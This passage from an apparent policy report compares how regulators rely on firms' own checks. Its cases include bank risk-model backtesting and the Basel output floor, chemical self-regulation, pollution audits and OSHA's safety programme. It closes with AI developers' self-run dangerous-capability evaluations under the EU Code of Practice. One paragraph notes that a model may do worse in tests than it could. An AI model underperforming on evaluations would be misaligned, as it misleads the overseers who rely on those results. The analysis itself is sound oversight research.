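Moving the boundary would not solve the problem. If the yellow zone began at three exceptions, it would miss only 12% of models with 98% coverage, but it would also catch 46% of sound models, so a yellow result would be weak evidence that a model was flawed. The Committee chose three zones because no single threshold kept both kinds of error low.

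#### Whether the penalty is large enough

The Committee meant the higher multiplier to bring a weak model back to the 99% standard. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage. If daily results follow a normal distribution, 98% coverage requires a loss estimate of 2.05 standard deviations, and 99% coverage requires 2.33. To make up the difference, the multiplier has to rise from 3 to 3 × 2.33/2.05, or about 3.4, the figure in the table.

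The same assumption shows what a bank could gain by using a model that it knows is weak. With 98% coverage, its loss estimate is about 88% of the correct figure, so with a fixed multiplier it would save 12% of its capital requirement. With the table, its multiplier averages 3.32, compared with 3.05 for a sound model. Its requirement is then

0.88 × 3.32 / 3.05 = 0.96

of what it would be with a sound model. The penalties take back about two-thirds of the saving. For a model with 97% coverage they take back about four-fifths, and again leave the bank with a saving of about 4%. The bank also risks an investigation or losing permission to use the model, so deliberate underestimation looks like a poor bet. However, real trading losses include more extreme days than a normal distribution allows for, and the Committee acknowledged that larger increases might then be necessary.

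#### Who has to explain the exceptions

In the yellow zone, the supervisor should normally raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is fundamentally sound. The Committee put the burden of proof on the bank, whereas the NRC must find grounds to intervene once it has renewed a reactor's licence.

The bank can support its case by explaining each exception and by backtesting parts of its business separately. If an overseas office reported its positions wrongly, the higher multiplier should apply, and the bank could lose its permission to use the model if the fault is serious. If markets moved in a way almost no model would have predicted, the supervisor can be more lenient. The increase in the multiplier is supposed to be automatic in the red zone, except in extraordinary circumstances.

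The count treats a day when the bank lost ten times its estimate the same as a day when it lost slightly more than the estimate, although supervisors may take the size of a loss into account. Fees earned during the day can also hide a trading loss. The Committee therefore urged banks to run a second test, calculating what they would have gained or lost if they had kept the previous day's closing positions.

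The assumption that exceptions on different days are independent is harder to fix. Exceptions cluster when markets are in turmoil, and supervisors are then reluctant to demand more capital. When markets became volatile at the start of the pandemic in 2020, the European Central Bank (ECB) temporarily lowered a separate part of the multiplier to offset the increase caused by exceptions. It was reasonable not to treat a global shock as a fault in each bank's model, but banks learned that the penalty may shrink when it would apply to many of them at once.

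The first stage also came before any formal backtesting results. Banks could use their models to calculate capital requirements from the end of 1997 at the latest, but supervisors did not have to make the first formal count until the end of 1998. Supervisors could ask for backtests earlier and use them when deciding whether to approve a model.

The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, a newer version of the rules, adds a second test of whether the risk model explains the profits and losses that a trading desk reports. Each desk also has to pass its own backtest. If a desk has more than 12 exceptions to its 99% estimate in a year, the bank must calculate that desk's capital by the standard method. The limit is lenient, since a model whose estimate covered losses on just 97% of days would exceed it in only about 4% of years. But testing each desk separately allows a supervisor to stop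 relying on one desk's model without rejecting the whole bank's.

### Why loans are harder to test

A bank can't run 250 useful tests a year on its loan models, because the estimates are for defaults over a whole year. Suppose a bank has 1,000 corporate borrowers, each with a 1% chance of default, but estimates the chance at 0.5%. It expects five defaults a year and will have ten on average. If the supervisor wants to limit wrongful objections to accurate estimates to 5% of the time, it can't object until there are at least ten defaults. The bank will reach that number in only about 54% of years.

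This calculation again assumes that losses are independent, but defaults cluster in recessions even more clearly than trading losses do in market turmoil. In a long boom, a bank's default estimates can be far too low and still exceed actual defaults every year. The supervisor may discover the error only in the recession, when the bank needs the capital it lacks.

A bank may have no defaults to count among its safest borrowers. By the rule of three, 300 yearly observations without a default are compatible with a default rate as high as 1%. Basel II let banks use a rate as low as 0.03% for a company. On the €100 million loan described earlier, the formula would require about €1.2 million of capital at 0.03% and €7.4 million at 1%. Two honest banks with the same record of no defaults could therefore arrive at very different requirements, and regulators would find it hard to detect a bank that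 deliberately chose too low a rate.

### Whether banks' estimates were accurate

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines German banks after Basel II came into force in 2007. The banks moved their loan portfolios to the new approach in stages, so a single bank could have some loans whose capital requirements depended on its own risk estimates and others that still had fixed weights. The economists found that banks systematically underreported risk on loans where they used their own estimates, and did so more when they had more to gain. A 2016 version of the paper found that the banks' estimated default rates were between 0.5 and 1 percentage point too low.

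The 2008 financial crisis does not explain this, because it hit both groups of loans. Banks did not choose at random which portfolios to move first, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But banks also charged higher interest on loans made under the new approach, which suggests that their lending staff knew these loans were riskier than the official estimates implied. Basel II tried to prevent such a gap by requiring banks to run their business with the same ratings they used to calculate capital requirements.

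*Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2018), by Plosser and Santos, avoids the problem of comparing different loans by using American data on large loans that several banks made jointly, so that each bank assessed the same borrower. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, and the gap in estimated default probability across a portfolio could be as large as one percentage point. The low-capital banks' estimates were also less closely related to the interest rates on the loans. Honest differences of opinion should not depend on how much a bank needs to reduce its capital requirement, although the comparison cannot show which bank was right about a borrower.

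The Basel Committee made a similar comparison in 2013, when it asked 32 large banks to assess the same hypothetical portfolio of loans to governments, banks and companies. Starting from a capital ratio of 10%, the differences in their assessments would have moved most banks' ratios by no more than one percentage point, and the most extreme by about two points in either direction. In a separate exercise on trading models, the highest capital requirement for one diversified portfolio was more than twice the lowest, partly because national supervisors had imposed different multipliers.

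The Committee's work also supports the case for models. The Committee found that up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights came from real differences in their assets. Fixed weights would hide many of those differences and restore banks' incentive to choose the riskier of two borrowers with the same weight. Models can therefore be more informative than fixed weights even when some of them are biased. Supervisors still need to find the biased ones by examining how the models work as well as their results.

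### The European Central Bank's review

The ECB became the supervisor of the euro area's largest banks in 2014 and inherited models that national supervisors had approved. It began reviewing them in 2016. The ECB (2021) reported that it had carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks and made more than 5,000 findings. The review increased banks' risk-weighted assets by €275 billion.

The ECB estimated that about a third of the findings had a material effect on capital requirements, governance or how banks controlled risk. In almost all the credit investigations, it found weaknesses with a high or very high impact in estimates of how much the bank would lose if a borrower defaulted. National supervisors had approved these models, and banks were supposed to validate them every year.

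Reuters' *ECB finds top euro zone banks underreport risk* (2021) gives the increase as 12% of risk-weighted assets. That figure probably refers to the assets covered by the models that the ECB examined, because it can't refer to all of the banks' risk-weighted assets. A 12% rise in the total would have lowered a core capital ratio of 15% by about 1.6 percentage points, but *ECB's models review heaped €275bn of extra RWAs on banks*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reports an average fall of 0.71 points.

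Not all of the €275 billion is proven underreporting. The ECB's *TRIM project report* (TRIM stands for targeted review of internal models) explains that investigators concentrated on the topics most likely to cause unjustified differences between banks, rather than examining a random sample. A supervisor may also add capital because a bank's data are too poor to support its estimate, even if nobody knows the estimate is wrong. But the evidence is consistent with the German study, and the ECB had access that outside economists lack.

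Investigators also found 900 issues in the trading models of 31 banks and rated more than a quarter of them highly severe, Risk.net reports in *ECB's Trim found 900 flaws with 31 banks' market risk models*. Fixing the issues added only €11 billion to risk-weighted assets, or 4% of the total increase. Daily backtesting may have kept the errors small, but trading also makes up a much smaller share of most banks' risk-weighted assets than lending does.

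The ECB concluded that banks could keep using their models, but it restricted some banks' use of them to protect capital levels, according to Management Solutions' *TRIM Project Report*. It reached this conclusion after checking the models itself, which took several years. By then, banks had already been using many of the models to calculate their capital requirements for a decade.

### The output floor

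The Basel Committee agreed on a simpler safeguard in 2017, as part of the reforms known as Basel III. The output floor limits how far a bank can lower its requirement by using its own models. The bank calculates its risk-weighted assets with its models and by the supervisors' standard method, then uses

max(model result, 72.5% × standard result)

If a bank's risk-weighted assets are €100 billion under the standardised approach and €50 billion under its own models, it must use €72.5 billion. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs €5.8 billion of capital instead of €4 billion.

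A supervisor can apply the floor without proving that a model is wrong, which is useful where defaults are too rare to test the model. But the floor only limits the damage from a biased model. Suppose the correct figure for this bank is €90 billion and its models give €75 billion. That figure is above the floor, so the calculation will not reveal the error.

The floor can also raise the requirement of a bank whose model is accurate. If a mortgage lender's loans are very safe and the correct figure is €50 billion, it still has to use €72.5 billion. Once a bank is at the floor, replacing a risky borrower with a safer one of the same standard weight no longer reduces its requirement, which brings back some of the incentive to lend to riskier borrowers that models were supposed to remove. The floor is still a sensible compromise for loans, because supervisors have little chance of measuring each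 model's bias accurately enough to correct it.

### The floor in late 2026

Most of Basel III has applied in the EU since 1 January 2025, with transitional rules, according to Mondaq's *Finansregulatorisk*. The floor began at 50% and is due to rise in steps to 72.5% in 2030. Some loans receive more lenient treatment until the end of 2032. The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has scheduled its version for January 2027, with a floor that starts at 60% and also reaches 72.5% in 2030.

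The United States has been stricter about loan models than the international standard requires. Its largest banks must calculate their capital requirements both by a standard method and with their own models, and meet the higher of the two, according to *Regulatory Capital* (2026) from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. A loan model can therefore raise a bank's requirement but cannot lower it below the standard figure. There is no such floor for trading risk, because both calculations use the bank's own value-at-risk model.

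In March 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and a third agency proposed to end this double calculation. Large banks would no longer use their own models for loans. They could still use them for trading risk, with approval for each desk, because trading produces enough data to test a model, according to Jones Day's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul Of Capital Framework Part I* (2026). This distinction makes sense, since a supervisor can test a model far better against 250 results a year than against a handful of defaults.

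For trading risk, the agencies left out the output floor and instead proposed to cap the requirement at the result of a new standard method. If that method gave €100 million for a bank, a model result of €60 million would lower the requirement to €60 million, but a model result of €130 million would leave it at €100 million. Banks would therefore have a strong reason to seek approval for models that give low figures, and little to lose if a model gave a high one.

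American regulators had fought to include the floor in the international agreement, according to Risk.net's *US blows the floors off Basel III*. Barr, who cast the only vote against the plan on the Federal Reserve's board, argued in *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals* (2026) that other countries would follow the American example and drop the floor too. He also wanted to keep the double calculation, because the two methods assess risk differently and large banks could easily continue to run the simple one. The proposal would rely on the Federal Reserve's supervisors to approve and monitor the trading models, and he noted that the Federal Reserve had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%.

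In *Statements on Bank Capital Proposals*, Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, defended the plan. She pointed out that its most significant departure from the international standard, the end of loan models, would give American banks higher requirements than their foreign competitors. According to Jones Day, the proposal would also increase risk-weighted assets for trading by about 20%, so the missing floor does not mean that trading requirements would fall overall. But Barr calculated that the trading changes would reduce the largest banks' total requirements by 5.8% once proposed changes to the Federal Reserve's stress tests are included. Whichever side's totals are used, the narrower objection remains that a cap, unlike a floor, gives no protection against a trading model that is too optimistic.

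On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress she expected the Federal Reserve to vote on the final rule by the end of the year (Schroeder 2026, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*).

Barr's prediction about other countries is already plausible. *Europe's next chore* (Wilkes, 2026) says the American decision has left the EU with difficult choices about its own floor. *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026) finds that, of several options, making the transitional relief permanent would give EU banks the biggest reduction by 2033. The European Commission published a report on banks' competitiveness in July 2026 and is expected to propose legislation in early 2027 (Mondaq, *The European Commission's Report On Banking Competitiveness*). Until the EU changes its law, the floor will keep rising on the existing schedule.

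## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In these six cases, only bank supervisors set in advance the consequences a firm would face for a bad result, and only for trading models. The other regulators mostly waited for the results before deciding what was good enough, and they nearly always decided to keep relying on the industry's own checks.

The table's Boeing column covers the trial that began in 2025, except where it gives earlier dates. The NRC held no trial before it cut inspections in 2026, so its column describes a single decision.

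| | Nuclear training | Ageing reactor parts | Nuclear inspection cut | Boeing certificates | Meat inspection | Bank risk models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted first | An accreditation programme, mostly still a promise | Owners' promise to follow an unfinished guideline | Plants' safety record | Inspections by Boeing employees in alternate weeks | Sorting by company employees at volunteer plants | Models that banks had built for their own use |
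| Evidence at the decision | 610 self-evaluations, 369 accreditations, inconclusive examination results | NRC's technical review of the guideline | 25 years of industry-wide trends | "Comparable" findings over eight months | Contamination at pilot plants and other plants | Parallel runs for loans, daily backtests for trading |
| Comparison with the regulator's own checks | Yes, examinations and a review of 20 programmes | Partly, NRC staff watched some tests | None | Yes, in alternate weeks | Yes, but FSIS left most sample checks uncompiled | Only later, in the ECB's investigations |
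| Who could see the raw data | INPO and the NRC; the public saw pass rates | Owners and the NRC, which published bolt counts | Plants; the NRC now publishes fewer minor findings | Boeing and the FAA | FSIS, and GAO in part | Banks and supervisors |
| Renewal condition | "Desired results", undefined | An inspection plan, due before the extra years began | None | Five subjects without measurable standards | Numerical standards, but plants that missed them stayed in | A fixed penalty table for trading, yearly validation for loans |
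| What could end reliance | A training rule | An NRC order | A "significant decline" in safety, undefined | Withdrawal by the FAA, or expiry in 2028 | A court ruling; FSIS set no threshold | Loss of permission to use the model |
| What happened | A court required a rule, which then accepted accreditation | Tests found more cracking than expected, and the industry tested earlier | Hours fall by 38% or more; effects unknown | FAA took authority back in 2019 and 2022, returned it in 2026 | Permanent rules in 2014 and 2019 | ECB added €275 billion to risk-weighted assets, and banks kept their models |

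### Outcomes and process

The NRC decided two of the cases on process measures. It renewed its reliance on INPO mainly because plants had filed their self-evaluations and gained accreditation. It accepted the guideline for reactor parts on engineering arguments, before most plants had inspected anything under it. In the other four cases, the regulator could point at least partly to outcomes: reactor shutdowns, defects in finished aircraft, contaminated birds and trading losses.

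The cases offer more outcome evidence than one might expect, but most of it did not test the industry's own checks. Nuclear plants built their record while NRC inspectors continued to visit. The meat plants had volunteered and may have been cleaner to begin with. Boeing knew which weeks the FAA would be checking. There are two exceptions. Backtesting is a real test of trading models because a bank commits to a loss estimate and learns the next day whether the loss was larger. The ultrasonic tests of reactor bolts could also confirm or contradict the industry's schedule, and they showed that it was wrong.

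Whether a programme could have failed the regulator's test therefore matters more than whether the test measured outcomes or process. A test based on the number of accredited programmes, for example, would be hard to fail because that number could hardly go down.

### When reliance ended, and which conditions had force

No regulator in the table ended its reliance on the basis of inadequate results at a planned decision point. A court ended the NRC's policy on training, and the FAA withdrew Boeing's authority over the 737 MAX after two crashes. The clearest case of a regulator acting without an accident or a court order is the FAA's action on the 787 in February 2022, but by then defects had been disrupting Boeing's deliveries for more than a year. The ECB also restricted some banks' use of their models, after examining the models for several years.

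Perhaps most of these programmes deserved to continue, but it also matters what happens when the regulator does nothing. If the NRC had made no decision in 1987, plants would have carried on under INPO's programme. The meat pilot ran for more than a decade without a full evaluation. In a bank's parallel run, by contrast, the old method stays binding until the supervisor is satisfied, so the burden of delay falls on the bank. Bank of America had to change some of its models before it could finish its parallel run, which is the only planned decision point in the six cases that plainly made a firm fix something.

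Firms reliably met conditions that required a document by a set date. The nuclear industry finished its self-evaluations on time, and Exelon did the same with its inspection plan. But a firm can nearly always produce a document on time, whatever state its plant is in. Conditions that required a judgement, such as "desired results" or "effective implementation", have not so far led any regulator to withdraw anything.

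Numerical standards were not enough by themselves, since FSIS let plants that missed them stay in the pilot. The penalty table for trading models has more force because a bank's capital requirement is supposed to rise unless someone justifies an exception. But the ECB softened the effect in 2020, when many banks would have faced the penalty at the same time.

### What six cases cannot show

These six cases were chosen because they are well documented, which makes them a biased sample. Most of the documents come from auditors, courts and congressional committees, which usually get involved when somebody already suspects a problem. A programme that has worked quietly for 30 years produces few documents, and so does one that has failed without anyone noticing. Missing the quiet successes makes reliance look worse than it is, while missing the unnoticed failures makes it look better, and we can't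 tell from the cases which effect is larger. All six cases also involve well-staffed regulators in rich countries, and five are American.

The cases can therefore show how reliance goes wrong, but not how often. Studies that compare many firms are more useful for judging how often it does, though each covers only some of the conditions.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried regulating itself with almost no enforcement. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, partly because of the accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands. In 1989 the industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. Its codes list more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Each firm assesses its own progress once a year, and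 its chief executive signs the assessment.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, business-school researchers King and Lenox tested whether this worked, using data from 1987 to 1996. In those years, nobody outside a firm had to verify its assessment, and the association had expelled no member for falling short. King and Lenox weighted the emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored each facility by the gap between its predicted and actual emissions.

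Firms that polluted more than predicted were more likely to be members, and neither of two analyses found that membership helped. In one, members improved more slowly than other firms. In the other, which compared each firm with itself over time, the difference was not significant, but with that method the effect can be estimated only from firms that joined or left during the period.

The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by almost half over the period. But members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while other firms began to improve faster. Members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully, as King and Lenox acknowledge, or the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. Either way, falling emissions among members were no evidence that Responsible Care had caused the fall, though a regulator who looked only at members would probably have seen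 steady progress and renewed the programme.

INPO also relied on embarrassment among peers, but unlike the chemical association, it could report to a regulator with the power to act. King and Lenox note that INPO twice revealed its own assessment to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat introduced private pollution audits in 1996. Manufacturers later complained in court that the scheme was useless, especially since the pollution board had never acted on the reports, according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016). In 2010 the Gujarat High Court kept the scheme and ordered the board to act on the auditors' findings.

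The board had already asked researchers for help. In the experiment that followed, some auditors worked on Duflo and colleagues' terms: random assignment, pay from a common pool, back-checks and a bonus for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to submit a false reading, and the plants they audited cut their emissions by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the economists' research network. The reduction came from the worst polluters, so more accurate reports seem to have changed behaviour where it mattered most.

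The experiment could not separate the effects of these changes, but there is a good reason to keep them together. Random assignment and a fixed fee remove an auditor's reason to please the plant, but the auditor could still save money by skipping the visit and inventing a plausible number. A back-check is the obvious way to catch that.

In 2015 the board extended the reforms across the state. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plant nor an official can choose them. The plant pays a fixed price. The industry still funds its own audits, but an auditor can no longer win business by being lenient. J-PAL reports no new measurement of the auditors' accuracy since the change. The 80% figure comes from a period when researchers were watching closely, and the permanent scheme may do worse.

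### Self-policing and inspection

*Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Facilities with a history of poor compliance were significantly less likely to follow through on a commitment to regulate themselves. *Virtue or Else* (Ruvinsky), a magazine summary of the research, reports that surveillance by regulators did more than threats to make firms keep that commitment. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation can be useful but cannot replace traditional enforcement.

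The same researchers found some support for reducing inspections. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short (2011) found that regulators shifted enforcement away from firms that voluntarily reported their own violations. Firms that reported violations and committed to self-policing later improved their compliance and environmental performance, which suggests that the lighter treatment was justified. In an earlier version of the paper, however, Toffel and Short found evidence of these effects only among facilities with clean records.

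Firms chose whether to come forward, and those already improving may have been more willing to. Still, this is the best evidence that a regulator can sometimes inspect less without harm, and it supports doing so selectively. The NRC's 2026 cut applied to every plant, including any that would not have qualified on its own record.

### The Voluntary Protection Programs

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run a large version of two-stage reliance since 1982. Workplaces that join its Voluntary Protection Programs are exempt from routine inspections, although OSHA still inspects after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. To join, a workplace needs a good safety system and an injury rate below its industry's average in at least one of the past three years. Three to five OSHA staff check the workplace on site for about four days. Sites in the top tier, called Star,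 then assess themselves every year. When GAO reviewed the programme, OSHA also had to visit and reapprove these sites every three to five years.

On paper, OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs had a baseline, a review date and a numerical trigger. If a site's three-year injury rate rose above the industry average, OSHA's regional office had to put the site on an improvement plan or on conditional status for a year. GAO's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009) examined how well this worked.

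In 2007, 12% of the sites had at least one injury or illness rate above their industry's average. OSHA's national office did not check whether its regions had done anything about these sites. One site kept its Star status even though its rate was 7.5 points above the average and had been above average in each of the previous four years.

Workers died at 30 sites between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of them stay in the programme until their next scheduled review, including one that had three separate fatal incidents. It gave five sites conditional status, and five left voluntarily. The other three were still awaiting the results of an investigation. One site kept its Star status after OSHA cited it for ten violations in connection with a death, seven of them serious.

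The 32 deaths do not by themselves show that these workplaces were dangerous. They occurred over less than six years, while the programme grew from about 520,000 workers to 885,000, so the rate was around one death a year per 100,000 workers. Dividing all 5,800 workplace deaths in the country in 2007 by the 112.5 million private-sector workers gives about five per 100,000. The comparison favours the programme, because its mix of industries is different and a site needs a low injury rate to join. But it does suggest that GAO found poor oversight more than unsafe workplaces.

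OSHA's officials defended the programme with another comparison, saying that members' injury rates were about half their industries' averages and that no further evaluation was necessary. But the programme admits only workplaces with low injury rates, so its members would have low rates even if it had no effect. The figures were also unreliable. At 35% of the sampled sites with usable data, the site's reported rate differed from the one OSHA noted on its visit. One site reported zero when the true rate was 1.7. In almost 80% of cases, regional offices had not obtained the permission they needed to see medical records, so they could not properly verify the rates. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programme's requirements to pressure workers not to report injuries.

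OSHA's national office made matters worse by giving the regions targets for approving new sites, and membership doubled in five years. The offices that had to recruit members also had to decide which ones to remove.

OSHA accepted the recommendations on documentation and internal controls, and its acting head ordered changes in August 2009 (Barab, 2009, *Improving Administration of the Voluntary Protection Programs*). The programme continues. Under OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), a Star site that falls below the standard has 90 days to meet it again and must then maintain it for a year. Some sites can qualify for a compressed reapproval, which still covers every element but concentrates on recent changes and the site's latest self-evaluation. OSHA says employees of other member sites help review those self-evaluations.

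### Conditions that justify reliance

The cases and studies suggest eight conditions. In the table, "strong" means that an experiment supports the condition, "moderate" means that comparisons of many firms or several of the cases support it, and "weak" means that the support is mostly argument. "Mixed" means that the condition worked in some places and failed in others.

| Condition | What it requires | Evidence |
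|---|---|---|
| Independence in pay and assignment | The firm neither chooses its checker nor negotiates the fee | Strong, in combination with back-checks |
| Back-checks | Someone else repeats a random sample of the checks | Strong, in combination with independence |
| A regulator able to take the work back | The regulator keeps enough inspectors to resume, and goes on using some of them | Moderate |
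| A baseline | The regulator measures results before the change, at firms inside and outside the programme | Moderate |
| Access to raw findings | The regulator, and preferably outsiders, can see individual results | Moderate |
| Triggers set in advance | A stated result tightens or ends reliance unless someone justifies an exception | Mixed |
| A legal duty behind the programme | A firm that abandons the programme breaks the law | Mixed |
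| An end date | Reliance lapses unless the regulator renews it | Weak |

Inspectors' independence is the hardest condition to arrange. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want independent audits of AI companies, recommend only that someone urgently explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies. Back-checks are much easier and are the obvious place to begin, since a regulator can start them without changing who employs the inspectors.

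A regulator needs a baseline to tell a programme's effect from a general trend, and that baseline has to include firms outside the programme. Responsible Care would have looked like a success if King and Lenox had measured only its members.

Outsiders can check a regulator's claims when they have access to the raw findings, as they do for the NRC's examination results but not for the FAA's trial. Publication may also prompt regulators to act. The Indian state of Maharashtra rates large plants from one to five stars using government pollution tests and publishes the ratings. J-PAL describes pilot results in which publicly rated plants were more likely to receive a formal legal warning or similar communication from the regulator.

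Triggers work when they take effect by default, as they do for trading models, but fail if an official has to decide to use them, as at OSHA. End dates have the same weakness. For example, the FAA set Boeing's authority to expire in 2025, then renewed it without publishing whether Boeing had met the conditions. An end date is still useful because it forces a decision, but these cases don't show that it leads to better decisions.

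### Where the evidence conflicts

The cases give mixed evidence on whether industry programmes need a legal duty behind them. American nuclear plants met INPO's deadline with no training rule in force, though they expected one if they failed. Chemical firms faced no such threat from their association, and membership brought no measurable improvement. A credible threat of regulation may therefore partly substitute for a rule while the threat lasts. But a rule is not enough by itself, since Gujarat's manufacturers were required to have audits and the audits were still unreliable. Someone also has to check that firms run the required programmes honestly.

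King and Lenox think that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, while Short and Toffel's results suggest that surveillance matters more. These conclusions are compatible, because Responsible Care lacked both. When the budget is limited, funding inspectors first seems better, since a penalty is useless if nobody detects the violation.

Independence is harder to reconcile with expertise. The owners of Indian Point and Salem reported hundreds of suspect bolts in their own reactors, at great expense, while outside auditors in Gujarat reported false readings until their terms changed. Whether inspectors work for the company therefore doesn't determine whether they report honestly. But other people could examine the bolts afterwards. Who pays the inspector matters more when the finding is a judgement that leaves nothing to re-examine.

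Openness may also lead a firm's inspectors to write blander reports, as drug companies warned the FDA. None of the studies measures how much candour a regulator loses by publishing, so the strength of this objection is unknown. A reasonable compromise would be to give the regulator everything and the public the totals, and the NRC came close to this in 1987.

The cases also suggest a ninth condition, that someone other than the office that approved a programme should review it. GAO exposed the weak evidence for the meat pilot and the failures at OSHA, and the transport department's inspector general did the same for Boeing. The ECB found thousands of faults in bank models that national supervisors had approved. Regulators can be candid about their own programmes. The NRC's staff reported INPO's disappointing results in full in 1987, but they then recommended that the commissioners continue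 the arrangement.

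## AI developers' own safety evaluations and what the law now does with them

The companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release and decide for themselves whether the results are good enough. US law mostly requires them to disclose these tests. The EU can also order a model off the market, but neither the US nor the EU approves models in advance, so the developer usually makes the final decision on whether to release a model.

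### How a developer tests its own model

A developer-run evaluation starts with a threat model, an account of who might use the AI model to cause harm and how. It might describe a small group with some biology training that wants help making a dangerous virus. The developer then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it would consider the model dangerous without stronger safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a threshold called CB-2 for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

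Evaluators can't ask anyone to build a weapon, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, simulated computer networks, and experiments that compare what people can do with and without the model's help. These substitutes can overstate or understate the risk. A model that answers virology questions well may be little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory, and one that answers badly may still help that person with the step they are stuck on.

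A model may also do worse in a test than it could, so evaluators try to draw out its best performance, a practice called elicitation. They can give it tools, more time to reason or extra training. They can also test a version with fewer safeguards, because a refusal to answer reveals little about ability. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists examples from developers' reports, including flexible limits on how much text a model may produce in cyber tests, and scoring that counts a success if any of five attempts works.

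These choices matter a great deal. If a model has a chance *p* of success on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in five is

1 − (1 − *p*)^5

When *p* is 20%, this comes to 67%. A developer could honestly report either figure. The 20% figure is closer to what a casual user would experience, and the 67% figure is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve if they could recognise a correct answer.

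Finally, the developer decides whether the model has crossed the threshold and publishes its reasons in a system card, a long report usually released with the model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, the company judged Opus 5 no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it already offered to the public. It had assessed Fable 5 as posing very low alignment risk (roughly, the risk that a model acts against its developer's intentions) and saw no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, uses a similar comparison after tests on chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes misalignment.

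Comparing a new model with an older one saves work, but it makes the verdict on Opus 5 only as reliable as the verdict on Fable 5. Anthropic releases models of that class in two forms. Its *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 explains that the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and that Fable's additional safeguards block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. In June Anthropic had written that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", yet it judged that the model had not crossed CB-2. That judgment may well be right, but it rests on a fine distinction that the company drew about its own product.

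These verdicts are all Anthropic's own. There is more outside evidence for OpenAI's verdict on GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and British government testers also found worrying behaviour in simulated attacks. OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after classing it, but kept its full cyber abilities for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). A developer therefore chooses both the threshold and what happens when a model crosses it.

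### The European Union

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate those models and reduce the risks they find. The European Commission says this applies only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. These companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which includes safety requirements. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that does not sign must still meet Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

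Under the Code, each company defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and include at least one that the model has not reached. The company then judges whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for problems such as tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability. It promises to go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. In Europe, then, a signatory's own result has a formal effect, because it is supposed to determine whether the release goes ahead. But the same company sets the standard, runs the test and interprets the result.

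The company must also write a report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, before it puts the model on the market. The report has to contain:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks
- at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more if the AI Office asks
- a detailed justification for considering the risks acceptable
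- the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold

Under the last item, a developer in effect drafts its own renewal conditions. The random samples are also valuable because they let the regulator see more than the developer's summary. However, the Code does not require the AI Office to approve the report, and the developer does not have to wait for an answer.

#### Outside evaluators and the exceptions

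The Code requires signatories to use independent external evaluators as well as their own staff. These evaluators should have enough time and suitable access, including to the model version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

A company can go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when it has searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one, provided that it allows for the extra uncertainty. The second is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially increase the risk, and the company must know of no other difference that would materially increase it.

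The earlier model can qualify because its developer judged the risk acceptable and sent the AI Office a report, even if the AI Office never agreed. Models released before the Code can qualify too. A series of models could therefore depend on one self-assessment. If the earlier model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another suitable model for comparison or complete the work it skipped. Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5 takes a similar form, but this does not mean Anthropic used the exemption.

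The first draft of the Code gave the regulator a larger role than the final version, in which the developer chooses the evaluator. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported that the draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by bodies such as the AI Office and appropriate third parties.

#### What the Commission can do

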